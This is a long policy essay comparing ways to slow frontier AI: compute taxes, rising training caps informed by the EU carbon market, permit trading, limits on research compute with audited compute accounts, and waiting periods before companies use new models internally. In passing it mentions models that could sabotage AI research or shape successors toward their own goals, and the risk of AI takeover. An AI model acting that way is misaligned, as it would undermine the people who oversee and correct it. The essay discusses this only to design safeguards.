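An elasticity of 1 describes a developer with a fixed compute budget, which buys half as much when the price doubles. But investors can add to frontier developers' budgets. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable, so their spending depends on outside money. If investors responded to a 100% tax by raising a developer's budget by half, it could still buy 75% of the compute it wanted, and the delay would shrink from six months to two and a half. If they doubled the budget, there would be no delay. They might instead decide that a taxed industry is a worse investment and put in less. Their response would depend largely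 on how much they expect to gain if the developer leads, which outsiders can't easily observe. Alphabet and Meta can pay out of profits from their other businesses, so a fee might hurt them less than it hurts their unprofitable rivals.

Chip sellers could also bear part of the tax. *A Novel IaaS Tax Model*, a paper about taxing rented cloud computing, applies the standard rule that whichever side responds less to price bears more of the tax. If factories are already producing all the chips they can, sellers may cut their prices, and buyers will get the same number of chips. In the delay formula, a supply elasticity η changes ε to εη/(ε + η). If both elasticities are 1, the six-month delay becomes three months. This matters most for a tax on all computing, because if only frontier developers pay, sellers can keep their prices up by selling to other customers.

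Developers may pass the cost on to their own customers too. Faivre and Cen don't regard that as a failure, since higher prices reduce the taxed activity, but they warn that the burden could fall on smaller companies and poorer users. They also argue that a tax should fall close to production when the harm comes from production and is hard to reverse. By that reasoning, a fee meant to reduce the risks of frontier development should be charged on research compute or training runs.

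### Rates that rise with scale

A flat rate is simple, but it charges a university and a frontier developer the same for each FLOP. Exempting small users would remove most taxpayers while still taxing most frontier compute. Faivre and Cen also argue for care with small users because a tax on all training would push companies that adapt other firms' models to use them unmodified, even where an adapted model would suit the job better.

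In 2023, for a hackathon about slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence, Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training AI models. The fee depends on the number of parameters in the final model, the bytes of data used to train it and a price per byte that varies with the type of data. Models below a threshold pay nothing. Developers who continue training an existing model pay for the data they add.

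Sammet and Wale set the price so that the fee for ChatGPT, at 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, would have been $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of its training run. They calculated that the fee for a small model that detects skin cancer would be very low at the same price. At ε = 1 and fourfold growth, the delay formula gives a delay of nearly four years for a 20,000% tax, although nobody knows whether the elasticity would hold at such a rate.

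Sammet and Wale considered convex fees, which rise faster than the model grows, but preferred linear ones. Suppose the government sets the fee at $1 trillion for the size of model that it thinks dangerous, and then someone builds an equally capable model with half the parameters. A linear fee would still be $500 billion, while a steeply convex one might be a millionth of the original amount. Under a linear fee, developers also gain nothing by feeding in their data in small batches. Sammet and Wale acknowledge that companies that had already trained large models would keep their advantage. Data has become a poorer measure of compute since 2023, because developers now get more of their gains from post-training, which can use a great deal of compute on little new data.

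Zvi favoured a tax that rises more than proportionally with compute, data and model size. The case for this is stronger than Sammet and Wale allow, because a rising rate can slow growth without new legislation. Suppose a developer's research compute is exempt up to today's level, and the rate on each further unit is 100% at twice that level, 300% at four times and 700% at eight times. These are the rates in the three-year schedule above, tied to research compute instead of the date. With ε = 1, a developer that would otherwise increase its research compute fourfold a year will increase it twofold for as long as the rule lasts. If demand grows more slowly than expected, the rate rises more slowly too.

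The drawback is that the fee depends on who counts as one developer. If the rate rises in a straight line between those points, a company using eight times the exempt amount of compute owes 24.5 times what the exempt amount costs. Two companies that each use four times the exempt amount owe a combined 9 times that cost. The government would need rules for when joint ventures and subsidiaries count as one developer. Smaller rivals would also pay a much lower fee per unit of compute as they caught up.

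### Raising money or slowing development

Most of the AI taxes that politicians proposed in 2026 were meant to raise money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a House bill from Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Casar has also called for an AI tax "to slow down job loss". The 2% rate doesn't apply to research compute, but if it did, the delay formula would give a delay of about five days.

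Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that the two aims "pull in opposite directions". A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money can do little to slow AI. The table above supports this at any given rate, since the elasticities that give the longest delays also give the least revenue. But if ε is 1 or less, a higher rate always brings both more delay and more money. At ε = 1, a 10% tax raises 9% of what developers would have spent on compute without the tax, a 100% tax raises 50% and a 300% tax raises 75%. Only if ε is above 1 does revenue start to fall once the rate is high enough, and at ε = 1.5 it peaks at a rate of 200%.

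Raising revenue and slowing AI conflict more over what to tax. A finance ministry wants a broad, stable base and a low rate, which favors taxing customers' spending on AI services. A government trying to slow the frontier would tax the research compute of a few companies, at a rate high enough to change their plans. A tax on windfall profits could work well for revenue, but, as Gordon and Patel say, it would leave the investment behind the profits intact, so it would not slow AI.

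The Wall Street Journal covered the argument in May 2026. The Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026). Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, supported the tax mainly for its revenue, which he wanted to go directly to ordinary people, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Anton Korinek said the idea had become much more mainstream within three months.

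Korinek is less supportive than that remark suggests. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax today with "taxing steel during the industrial revolution" and prefer to tax what consumers spend on AI. They would consider taxing the resources that AI systems accumulate if those systems later came to run companies and reinvest most of the proceeds. Albrecht reports that Korinek, who holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, also thinks a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money".

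Several opponents object that the tax would hit useful work. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, told the Journal that it would raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Albrecht makes the same point using a standard result in tax theory, that governments should tax final products and not the inputs to production. That result concerns raising revenue, and a tax that corrects a harm needs a separate argument. Albrecht suspects that computing does more uncounted good than harm, through the inventions it makes possible, but admits that a compute tax may be sensible for someone who wants less AI. Restrepo's objection is much weaker against a fee on a few developers' research compute, although such a fee would still delay any benefits from their next models.

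Others would repair the existing tax system. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford points out that a company that employs people pays more tax than one that does the same work with machines, and he would correct that first. Restrepo and two colleagues estimated effective tax rates of around 25% on labour and closer to 5% on equipment and software, according to Michel in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. Evening out those rates would reduce one incentive to automate but have little effect on a company racing to build a better model.

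*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, disputes the need for new revenue. It calculates that labour's share of national income, now about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1% a year over 73 years. It also puts at most 8% of jobs at high risk of automation. These figures are relevant if AI changes the economy at the usual speed, but supporters of a compute tax mostly expect faster change. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* responds that nobody knows enough about such a future to rewrite the tax code for it now. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts that a tax on AI chips is inefficient, but would hold one in reserve for an emergency in which other taxes are near their maximum and the government risks a debt spiral.

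### Computing that moves away

Restrepo, Albrecht, Michel and ITIF all warn that a tax in one country would drive computing abroad. Training is especially easy to move because it doesn't have to take place near customers. Albrecht names Canada and the Gulf states as likely destinations, and ITIF reports that AI firms are already looking for sites in Brazil and Mexico as American opposition to data centres grows. ITIF concludes that the tax would do little to slow AI worldwide. Its evidence suggests that data centres can move, but a developer that moves still loses time and pays for new buildings and power, which would slow it a little.

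The government could reduce this leakage by taxing the company instead of the site, so that an American developer would owe the same fee on research compute in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Foreign developers would still avoid the tax unless the government made payment a condition of selling models in its market. Zvi suggested a similar check on whether the developer of any model in use had paid. Faivre and Cen note that countries could limit relocation by adopting such taxes together, and that taxes on consumption are harder to avoid by moving. But consumption taxes don't cover most of the work of building new models, so a government that wants to slow the frontier can't just switch to one.

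## Training caps that change on a schedule

A government could also limit training runs directly. Under a scheduled cap, it sets the size of the largest legal run and announces in advance how that limit will change.

A cap on training compute can rise every year and still slow development if it rises more slowly than training runs would otherwise grow. Suppose the largest run today is 10^27 FLOP, which on Denain and Wu's assumptions would occupy a million chips for five to eleven weeks. If runs grow fourfold a year, they reach 10^29 FLOP in 3.3 years (log 100 / log 4). Under a cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP and doubles each year, they take 6.6 years (log 100 / log 2). After four years, the cap allows runs only a sixteenth as large as they would otherwise have been.

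The cap has to rise by a percentage each year, because a fixed annual increase soon becomes small relative to the cap. A cap that started at 10^27 FLOP and rose by 10^27 FLOP a year would double in its first year, grow by a tenth in its tenth year, and take 99 years to reach 10^29 FLOP.

Calero prefers a slowly rising cap to a short pause because nobody knows where the "critical window" lies. This is Calero's term for the range of capabilities in which safety work is most productive, close enough to a danger to study it but not yet in it. A pause that ends before the window opens adds no time inside it, and may shorten it if an overhang has built up. A cap that doubles every year makes each tenfold increase take 3.3 years instead of 1.7, so if it lasts long enough, it lengthens the window wherever that lies.

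The delay also depends on a forecast of how fast training runs would have grown without the cap. If they would have grown fivefold a year, Epoch AI's central estimate of the past trend, the doubling cap delays 10^29 FLOP by 3.8 years instead of 3.3. If they would have grown only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the computing power of AI chips sold, the delay is 1.6 years. If they would have grown less than twofold a year, the cap has no effect. European governments made a similar forecast for carbon emissions that turned out to be badly wrong.

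### Twenty years of the EU carbon cap

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, is the oldest cap-and-trade system still in force. Governments issue permits, called allowances, that each cover one tonne of carbon dioxide. They auction up to 57% of the permits and give the rest to companies free. Power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand in permits to cover their emissions. Since 2008 they have been able to save unused permits for later years, but they can't borrow from future ones.

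From 2013, the EU's emissions cap fell each year by 1.74% of a 2008–2012 baseline, or about 38 million tonnes. This took it from 2,084 million tonnes in 2013 to 1,816 million in 2020, according to *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a factsheet from ICAP, an international partnership of carbon-market authorities. The EU raised the annual reduction to 2.2% in 2021 and 4.3% in 2024, and it is due to reach 4.4% in 2028. The EU also made one-off cuts of 90 million permits in 2024 and 27 million in 2026. The 2026 cap for power stations and factories is 1,185 million tonnes.

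The early caps were far too loose. The financial crisis cut industrial output, and companies also used international credits for more than a billion tonnes between 2008 and 2012. The number of unused permits grew from about 950 million at the end of 2011 to 2 billion a year later, roughly a full year's cap. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported a price below €4 a tonne, against a historical average of €30.

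The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2014) attributed the surplus of emission allowances to a rigid auction schedule that did not adjust as demand moved with the economy, fuel prices and other climate policies. Emissions stayed under the cap, but the Commission feared that the surplus would lock Europe into high-carbon investment and make later cuts more expensive.

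The Commission first postponed the auction of 900 million permits until later in the decade, but its own analysis showed that the surplus would rebound in 2019 and 2020, when those permits returned to the market. It then proposed a reserve that would adjust auction volumes by formula. One option tied the adjustment to forecasts of economic growth, but the Commission preferred to tie it to the surplus, which also reflects falls in demand from causes such as renewable energy policy. The EU adopted the Market Stability Reserve in 2015 and started it in 2019.

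The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out the current formula. Once a year, the Commission calculates the surplus, meaning the permits issued so far minus those that companies have used and those in the reserve. The result determines the next twelve months of auctions:

| Surplus | Change to auctions |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withhold 24% of the surplus |
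| 833 to 1,096 million | Withhold the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Add 100 million from the reserve |

The surplus at the end of 2025 was 1,023 million emissions permits, so the EU is withholding 190 million permits between September 2026 and August 2027. Any permits in the reserve above 400 million become invalid.

The second row of the table fixes a flaw in the original design. The reserve used to take 24% of the surplus as soon as it passed 833 million, so a single extra permit could remove 200 million from the auctions. Perino, Willner and colleagues explain in *The EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* that this jump encouraged speculation, because the market could reach more than one equilibrium depending on what traders expected. The new rule removes the jump by taking only the excess over 833 million until the surplus reaches 1,096 million,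 where that excess equals 24% of the surplus. In October 2026 ministers approved a similar change to the reserve for a separate carbon market covering buildings and road transport, due to open in 2028. According to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026), that reserve will release permits gradually once the surplus falls below 260 million.

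Permit prices have recovered, rising tenfold between 2017 and 2021 to more than €80 and averaging €73 at auction in 2025. The reserve doesn't explain all of the rise, because traders also expected tighter climate targets. The surplus is about half its 2013 peak on the official count. The think tank Sandbag (2026) also counts permits in various reserves that could still reach the market, and puts the total at 1.7 times 2025 emissions.

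### What the reserve costs in complexity

Perino and colleagues found that the reserve works well against surprises. When the pandemic cut emissions, companies saved more permits, so the reserve withheld more. But it can do harm when companies see a change coming. If a country announces that its coal plants will close in ten years, companies expect permits to be plentiful later, so the price falls now. They then emit more and save fewer permits, the surplus shrinks, and the reserve withholds and cancels less. If the plants close after the reserve has stopped taking in permits, the closure can raise total emissions over the life of the system. Perino and colleagues would therefore adjust supply according to the price.

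This side effect was hard to foresee because, as *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (2026) points out, the EU designed the reserve without considering the price at which the market would settle. The paper describes itself as the first known attempt to model an optimal reserve directly, eleven years after the EU adopted one.

The formula hasn't stopped political changes either. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the cap's annual reduction to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, according to Dwyer's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* (2026). Under existing law, the cap would reach zero in 2039. The proposal would also halve the reserve's 24% rate from 2028. In October, governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to let the reserve keep 700 million valid permits instead of 400 million, according to The Brussels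 Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). A company planning a steelworks therefore has to forecast changes to the formula as well as the cap it would produce.

An AI regulator would have much less time to correct a mistake than the EU had. Six years passed between the EU's 2-billion-permit surplus and the start of its reserve, and at fourfold annual growth, training runs would grow about 4,000-fold in six years. But part of the EU's trouble came from letting companies save unused permits, and developers couldn't save unused room under a limit on the size of each run. If the government set the first limit four times too high and doubled it every year while runs kept growing fourfold, the cap would have no effect for two years and would then start to slow developers as planned.

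An adjustment rule could shorten that wait. For example, the limit might double only if the largest run of the previous year used at least half of it, and otherwise stay the same. But a developer could keep the limit rising by padding a run with useless computation to reach half the limit. The EU's experience suggests a regulator should expect such side effects and avoid sudden jumps in the formula.

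### Hard limits on training and running

The best-known proposal for capping AI compute has no schedule. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments limit the total compute that goes into any model's output to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 FLOP per second, about the theoretical peak of 100,000 current chips. Both limits are starting values, "adjustable as appropriate", but the chapter doesn't say when or by how much they should change. Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, and a limit that rose on a timetable would work against that goal.

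Unlike a training cap, the limit on running speed covers the gains from letting a finished model compute for longer. Aguirre's limit applies to each AI system, including networks of models that work together, so the regulator would have to decide when many copies working on one project count as a single system.

Developers would report their compute once it reached 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second, a hundredth of each limit. They would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and progress to cryptographic proof. The chips could also help enforce the limits. Manufacturers can build chips that connect only to a list of approved chips, which restricts the size of a cluster, or chips that stop after a set amount of computation until they receive a new licence. Aguirre argues that checking compliance would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. The United States and China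 would have to agree first, because developers could otherwise move.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose similar mechanisms for a "Compute Pause Button". They prefer to base a limit on compute rather than capability tests because a test can only find dangers that somebody thought to test for. An expert panel would review the limit regularly, and regulators would have the power to revise it quickly, as the European Commission can already do with the FLOP thresholds in the EU's AI Act. This would make the limit less predictable than one that follows a schedule, but would let regulators respond to new evidence.

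### Could developers trade permits?

A ceiling on each training run can't be tradable, because anyone could then buy the right to exceed it. Trading requires a cap on total compute, which the government divides into permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries would cap their total production of compute and robots. They would auction the permits, allow free trading and distribute the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The paper notes that the permits would be harder to evade than a tax, since companies would have to pay before they build.

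*AI Cap-and-Trade* instead proposes capping inference but not training. Companies could save or sell their spare allowances, and according to the paper, young companies would earn money that way. Carbon trading moves permits to the companies that value them most without increasing total emissions.

The company closest to the frontier is the likely buyer of research compute. Suppose one more unit of compute is worth $3 billion to the leader, which will sell the best model on the market, and $1 billion to a follower, whose model will face several equally good rivals. The follower will sell to the leader at any price in between. Calero generally likes how prices direct compute to its most valuable uses, but makes an exception when the highest bidders also bring the highest risk. Recursive self-improvement is the obvious example, because a company whose models speed up its own research gets more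 out of each chip-hour and can outbid companies whose models don't.

Developers could also use trading to exclude rivals. The European carbon market covers thousands of installations, but only a few companies are at the AI frontier, so a leader might buy permits just to keep others from using them. Saving permits would create another risk. If a developer's allocation doubled each year, from one unit to two, four and eight, and it saved the first three years' permits, it could use 15 units in the fourth year, almost twice that year's allocation.

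The government could allow trading but keep a ceiling on individual runs, or limit how many permits one company may hold. If five developers shared 50 units equally, a holding limit of 15 would let the leader expand by half, whereas unrestricted trading could let it buy nearly all of them. But such limits remove much of the saving that justified trading. Calero notes that fixed, equal caps make some risks worse, because they bind only the leaders and let more followers catch up.

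The initial allocation of permits also matters. The EU gave away about 90% of its carbon permits between 2008 and 2012, and industry outside the power sector received about 895 million more than it needed. If a government gave away compute permits according to past use, the largest developers would get the most, and every developer would have a reason to expand before the baseline year. An auction would avoid both problems but favour companies with rich backers.

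### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

The most serious weakness of a training cap is that developers keep learning to do more with each FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. At the central estimate, a FLOP becomes about 2.8 times as effective each year.

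The table shows how efficiency gains affect the cap that doubles yearly. Effective compute is FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the start. Runs without the cap would again grow fourfold a year.

| Compute needed for the same result halves every | 100-fold effective compute, no cap | 100-fold effective compute, with cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
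| 14 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 15 months |
| 8 months | 1.9 years | 2.7 years | 9 months |
| 5 months | 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 5 months |

At the central estimate, the cap produces less than a quarter of the delay that the FLOP figures alone suggest. The shortfall may be larger today, because Ho and colleagues measured text prediction while much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, and because AI models now do part of the research.

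A cap might slow some of the progress, though. Calero points out that many algorithmic advances only work at scale. The methods behind today's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, would have achieved little on a model the size of GPT-2 (2019), however much compute researchers had spent looking for them. If developers can't test ideas in very large runs, they may miss some of these advances. No one has measured the size of this effect.

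If the cap covers only pre-training, a developer can use 10^27 FLOP on pre-training and as much again on post-training. Aguirre's wording avoids this by counting all the compute that goes into a model's output. It is less clear how to count the compute an older model used to write training data for a new one, since that data may also have been used in other projects.

Regulators could lower the cap to offset better algorithms. If efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year, holding effective compute constant would mean lowering a cap of 10^27 FLOP to about 3.6 × 10^26 after one year. Even letting effective compute double annually would mean lowering it to about 7 × 10^26 after one year and 5 × 10^26 after two. A lower cap is harder to enforce because more companies can afford a run of that size and they need fewer chips for it. Aguirre accepts that limits may have to come down as algorithms improve,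 and that compute could eventually become largely irrelevant as a measure.

The regulator would also need to know how fast efficiency is improving. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad set of capabilities and lowering the limit whenever one reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. If a new model matched an old one with 60% of the FLOP, for instance, the limit could fall by 40%. But developers would then have a reason to hide efficient methods or deliberately do badly on the tests, because revealing their progress would lower their own limits. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term associated with factory managers who hid spare capacity so that planners wouldn't raise their targets.

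The other reply is to cap research compute, so that developers have less for the experiments that produce better algorithms. A training cap barely limits these experiments. If final runs take a tenth of research spending, halving spending on them saves a developer only 5% of its research budget, which it can put into more experiments. Calero would cap each company's total research compute and keep the training cap as a backstop, because a company could disguise scattered experiments as inference far more easily than one enormous run.

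## Limits on research compute, and waiting periods

Recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next, gives governments another reason to limit research as well as training runs. Compute-share rules cap the share of a company's compute that can go into making models more capable, and waiting periods delay when a company may use a new model in its own research.

How much each rule would achieve depends on how much of the research AI does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI caused 80% of the past year's speed-up in research at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the figure below 50%. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. If AI doubles the labour, progress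 speeds up by 46%. But faster researchers have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong reason to buy more compute. Doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what such a rule would do. Cutting research compute to a quarter, with labour unchanged, would slow progress to 54% of its former speed. But AI labour also runs on chips, so if AI did all the research, the same cut would reduce labour to a quarter as well, and progress would fall to a quarter of its former speed. A limit on research compute therefore slows progress more as companies automate more of their research.

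### Shares for customers and safety research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that the US government require frontier companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for research on making models more capable. Raising the customer share to 100% would in effect stop frontier development. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members disagree about whether to impose them sooner, but they all favour a moderate pilot now.

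For OpenAI, which used about half of its compute for research in 2025, that would be a tenfold cut. If the company's total compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would take about 20 months for 5% of the total to match the research compute it had before the cut (log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years). Like a constant tax, a fixed share delays growth in research compute without lowering its rate. The AI Futures Project also assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The effective cut would then be fivefold, and the delay about 14 months.

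The published-research requirement is meant to spare regulators from having to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. That is hard because most research probably does some of both, and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. If a company used its safety compute to improve its models, it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the published results free. The group would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the rules worked. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and auditors would decide on further exceptions. However, a company that doesn't want to reveal its best methods may leave them out of its safety experiments, which makes the experiments less relevant to its real models.

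The customer floor also has a loophole. An outside firm could use a developer's model to generate training data and sell the data back, so the developer's customers would in effect be doing its research. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check that outside inference was really for outsiders.

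A floor on safety compute might not slow capabilities at all without a floor on customers' compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, capabilities arrive later only if the extra safety compute comes from capabilities research rather than from customers. In the baseline, shifting customers' compute to safety research early still cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. This is probably in part because the model's regulator limits both how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed. The August plan increases customers' share, so the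 compute for safety would have to come from capabilities research.

### Disclosure first, then a cap

In November the group published a simpler plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would first publish audited accounts of their compute use, and then capabilities research would be limited to a small share of that compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very fast progress driven by automated AI research) by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to set up something more durable.

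Their example of a company's accounts, before and after a somewhat looser limit of about 20%, looks like this:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company in the example also trains on a little of its customers' usage, and Larsen and Dean count that part as capabilities compute too.

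Cutting the share of a company's compute used for capabilities from 64% to 15% divides capabilities compute by 4.3. If the company's compute grows fourfold a year, its capabilities compute would return to the old level after a year and a few weeks. That is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, but the match may be partly coincidence, since a delay in compute is not the same as a delay in capability.

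The cap also ties a company's research to its sales. To use one more chip for capabilities research under a 15% cap, a company has to use between five and six more chips for something else. That is much harder for a new company with a good research team and hardly any customers than for a developer with many customers. If idle chips count towards the total, a company could raise its allowance by buying chips and leaving them switched off.

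### How auditors would check the accounts

The accounts would start with a log of every job on every chip. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, what code and data it uses, how long it runs and on which type of chip. For customer use, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the output. AI agents can launch jobs, so the log would also link each agent to the jobs it starts. The company would then convert hours on different chips into a single unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours.

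Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the version on the plan's own website, suggest that companies publish the totals every two weeks, together with their methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would verify the report. At first the report would be part of the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Later it would go into a document that carries real penalties for false statements, such as a company's financial disclosures.

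Classifying compute is the step most open to dispute. Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that they can't define this crisply. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Under the November definition, that work would count against the 15%. This closes a loophole, but it discourages some safety research that companies would otherwise do on their newest models. Under the August plan, the company could do the same work with its safety compute as long as it published the results. The AI Futures Project also considered a compromise in which auditors would confirm that a project was safety research, estimate how much the company would gain from using its findings in frontier models, and adjust the floor to match.

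Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method would be enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They worry particularly about computing done outside the company's own accounts and capabilities research done under another label. Both can happen without anyone lying outright, because staff who know that a number has to come down will tend to resolve doubtful cases in the company's favour. Some customers' contracts also prevent the company from keeping transcripts, which makes it harder to check what those customers are doing.

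Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even against determined evasion. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. By the calculation above, that would reduce a delay of about 13 months to less than 10. The same error would more than double the 5% share in the August plan. A very low cap therefore needs much more accurate auditing than a moderate one, which is a good reason to start with a moderate cap.

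### Making companies wait to use their own models

A waiting period restricts which models a company can use for research without limiting its compute. Under Amodei's proposal, which Lifland quotes at length, for the first 60 to 90 days a company could not use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. An agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei points out that companies have used AI in their own research for years, for instance to write code that filters data, and that the danger lies in models building their successors without people understanding or intervening. The waiting period is an attempt to separate these two uses of AI.

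Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period of its own. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait as an alternative to compute shares. Under that rule, companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give the rest of society more time to adapt. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

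Someone still has to decide when the clock starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a detailed answer:

1. Developers save versions of a model, known as checkpoints, as training proceeds. For each checkpoint it wants to use, the developer sends an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
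2. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer can use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear only in long tasks or in large groups of agents, take longer to find.
3. The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum level of capability are exempt. A developer that wrongly treats a model as exempt pays a penalty.
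4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage.

Developers could keep training a checkpoint while they waited. annawang considered making them stop training too, but thought that they would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and that better algorithms would accumulate unused. The design combines a gradual element with a threshold. Regulators can lengthen the wait a few days at a time, but a model has to wait only if it is "substantially" more capable than the last one.

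A company could also use unmonitored chips to get around a waiting period, so Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that regulators need audited compute accounts to enforce waiting periods as well as caps. Auditors would also have to judge whether a use of a model counts as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks is feasible with some practice. The project would like exceptions for safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

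### What the models predict

Two groups have estimated how much time these waiting periods would gain. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for two milestones. The earlier is a superhuman AI researcher, which is as good as the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research, and the later is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

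| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The results agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's model. The wait delays later milestones more because it slows each round of research. Longer waits have diminishing returns in Gould and Bostock's results, where a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days per day of waiting and a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1.

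Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because researchers keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind. If a developer submits a checkpoint every 30 days and has to wait 60, its researchers always have a model between 60 and 90 days old. Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposal wouldn't provide that much time. Lifland calls the wait helpful but would make it longer.

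Even so, a short wait that applies to every model can slow development more than a longer one-time delay. Lifland's group estimates that a continuous 14-day wait would delay the white-collar milestone by about four weeks, compared with two or three days for Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training. The estimates for 60- to 90-day waits assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule covers only significantly better models, so a company that improved its models in small steps might avoid part of the delay.

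### A loop with a delay

A simple equation shows how a wait slows research that feeds on itself. Let A stand for the capability of a company's models, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that progress is proportional to the capability of the model doing it. Without a wait, dA/dt = kA, and capability grows exponentially at a rate of k per year. With a wait of τ years, the researchers have to use the model from τ years ago:

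dA/dt = kA(t − τ)

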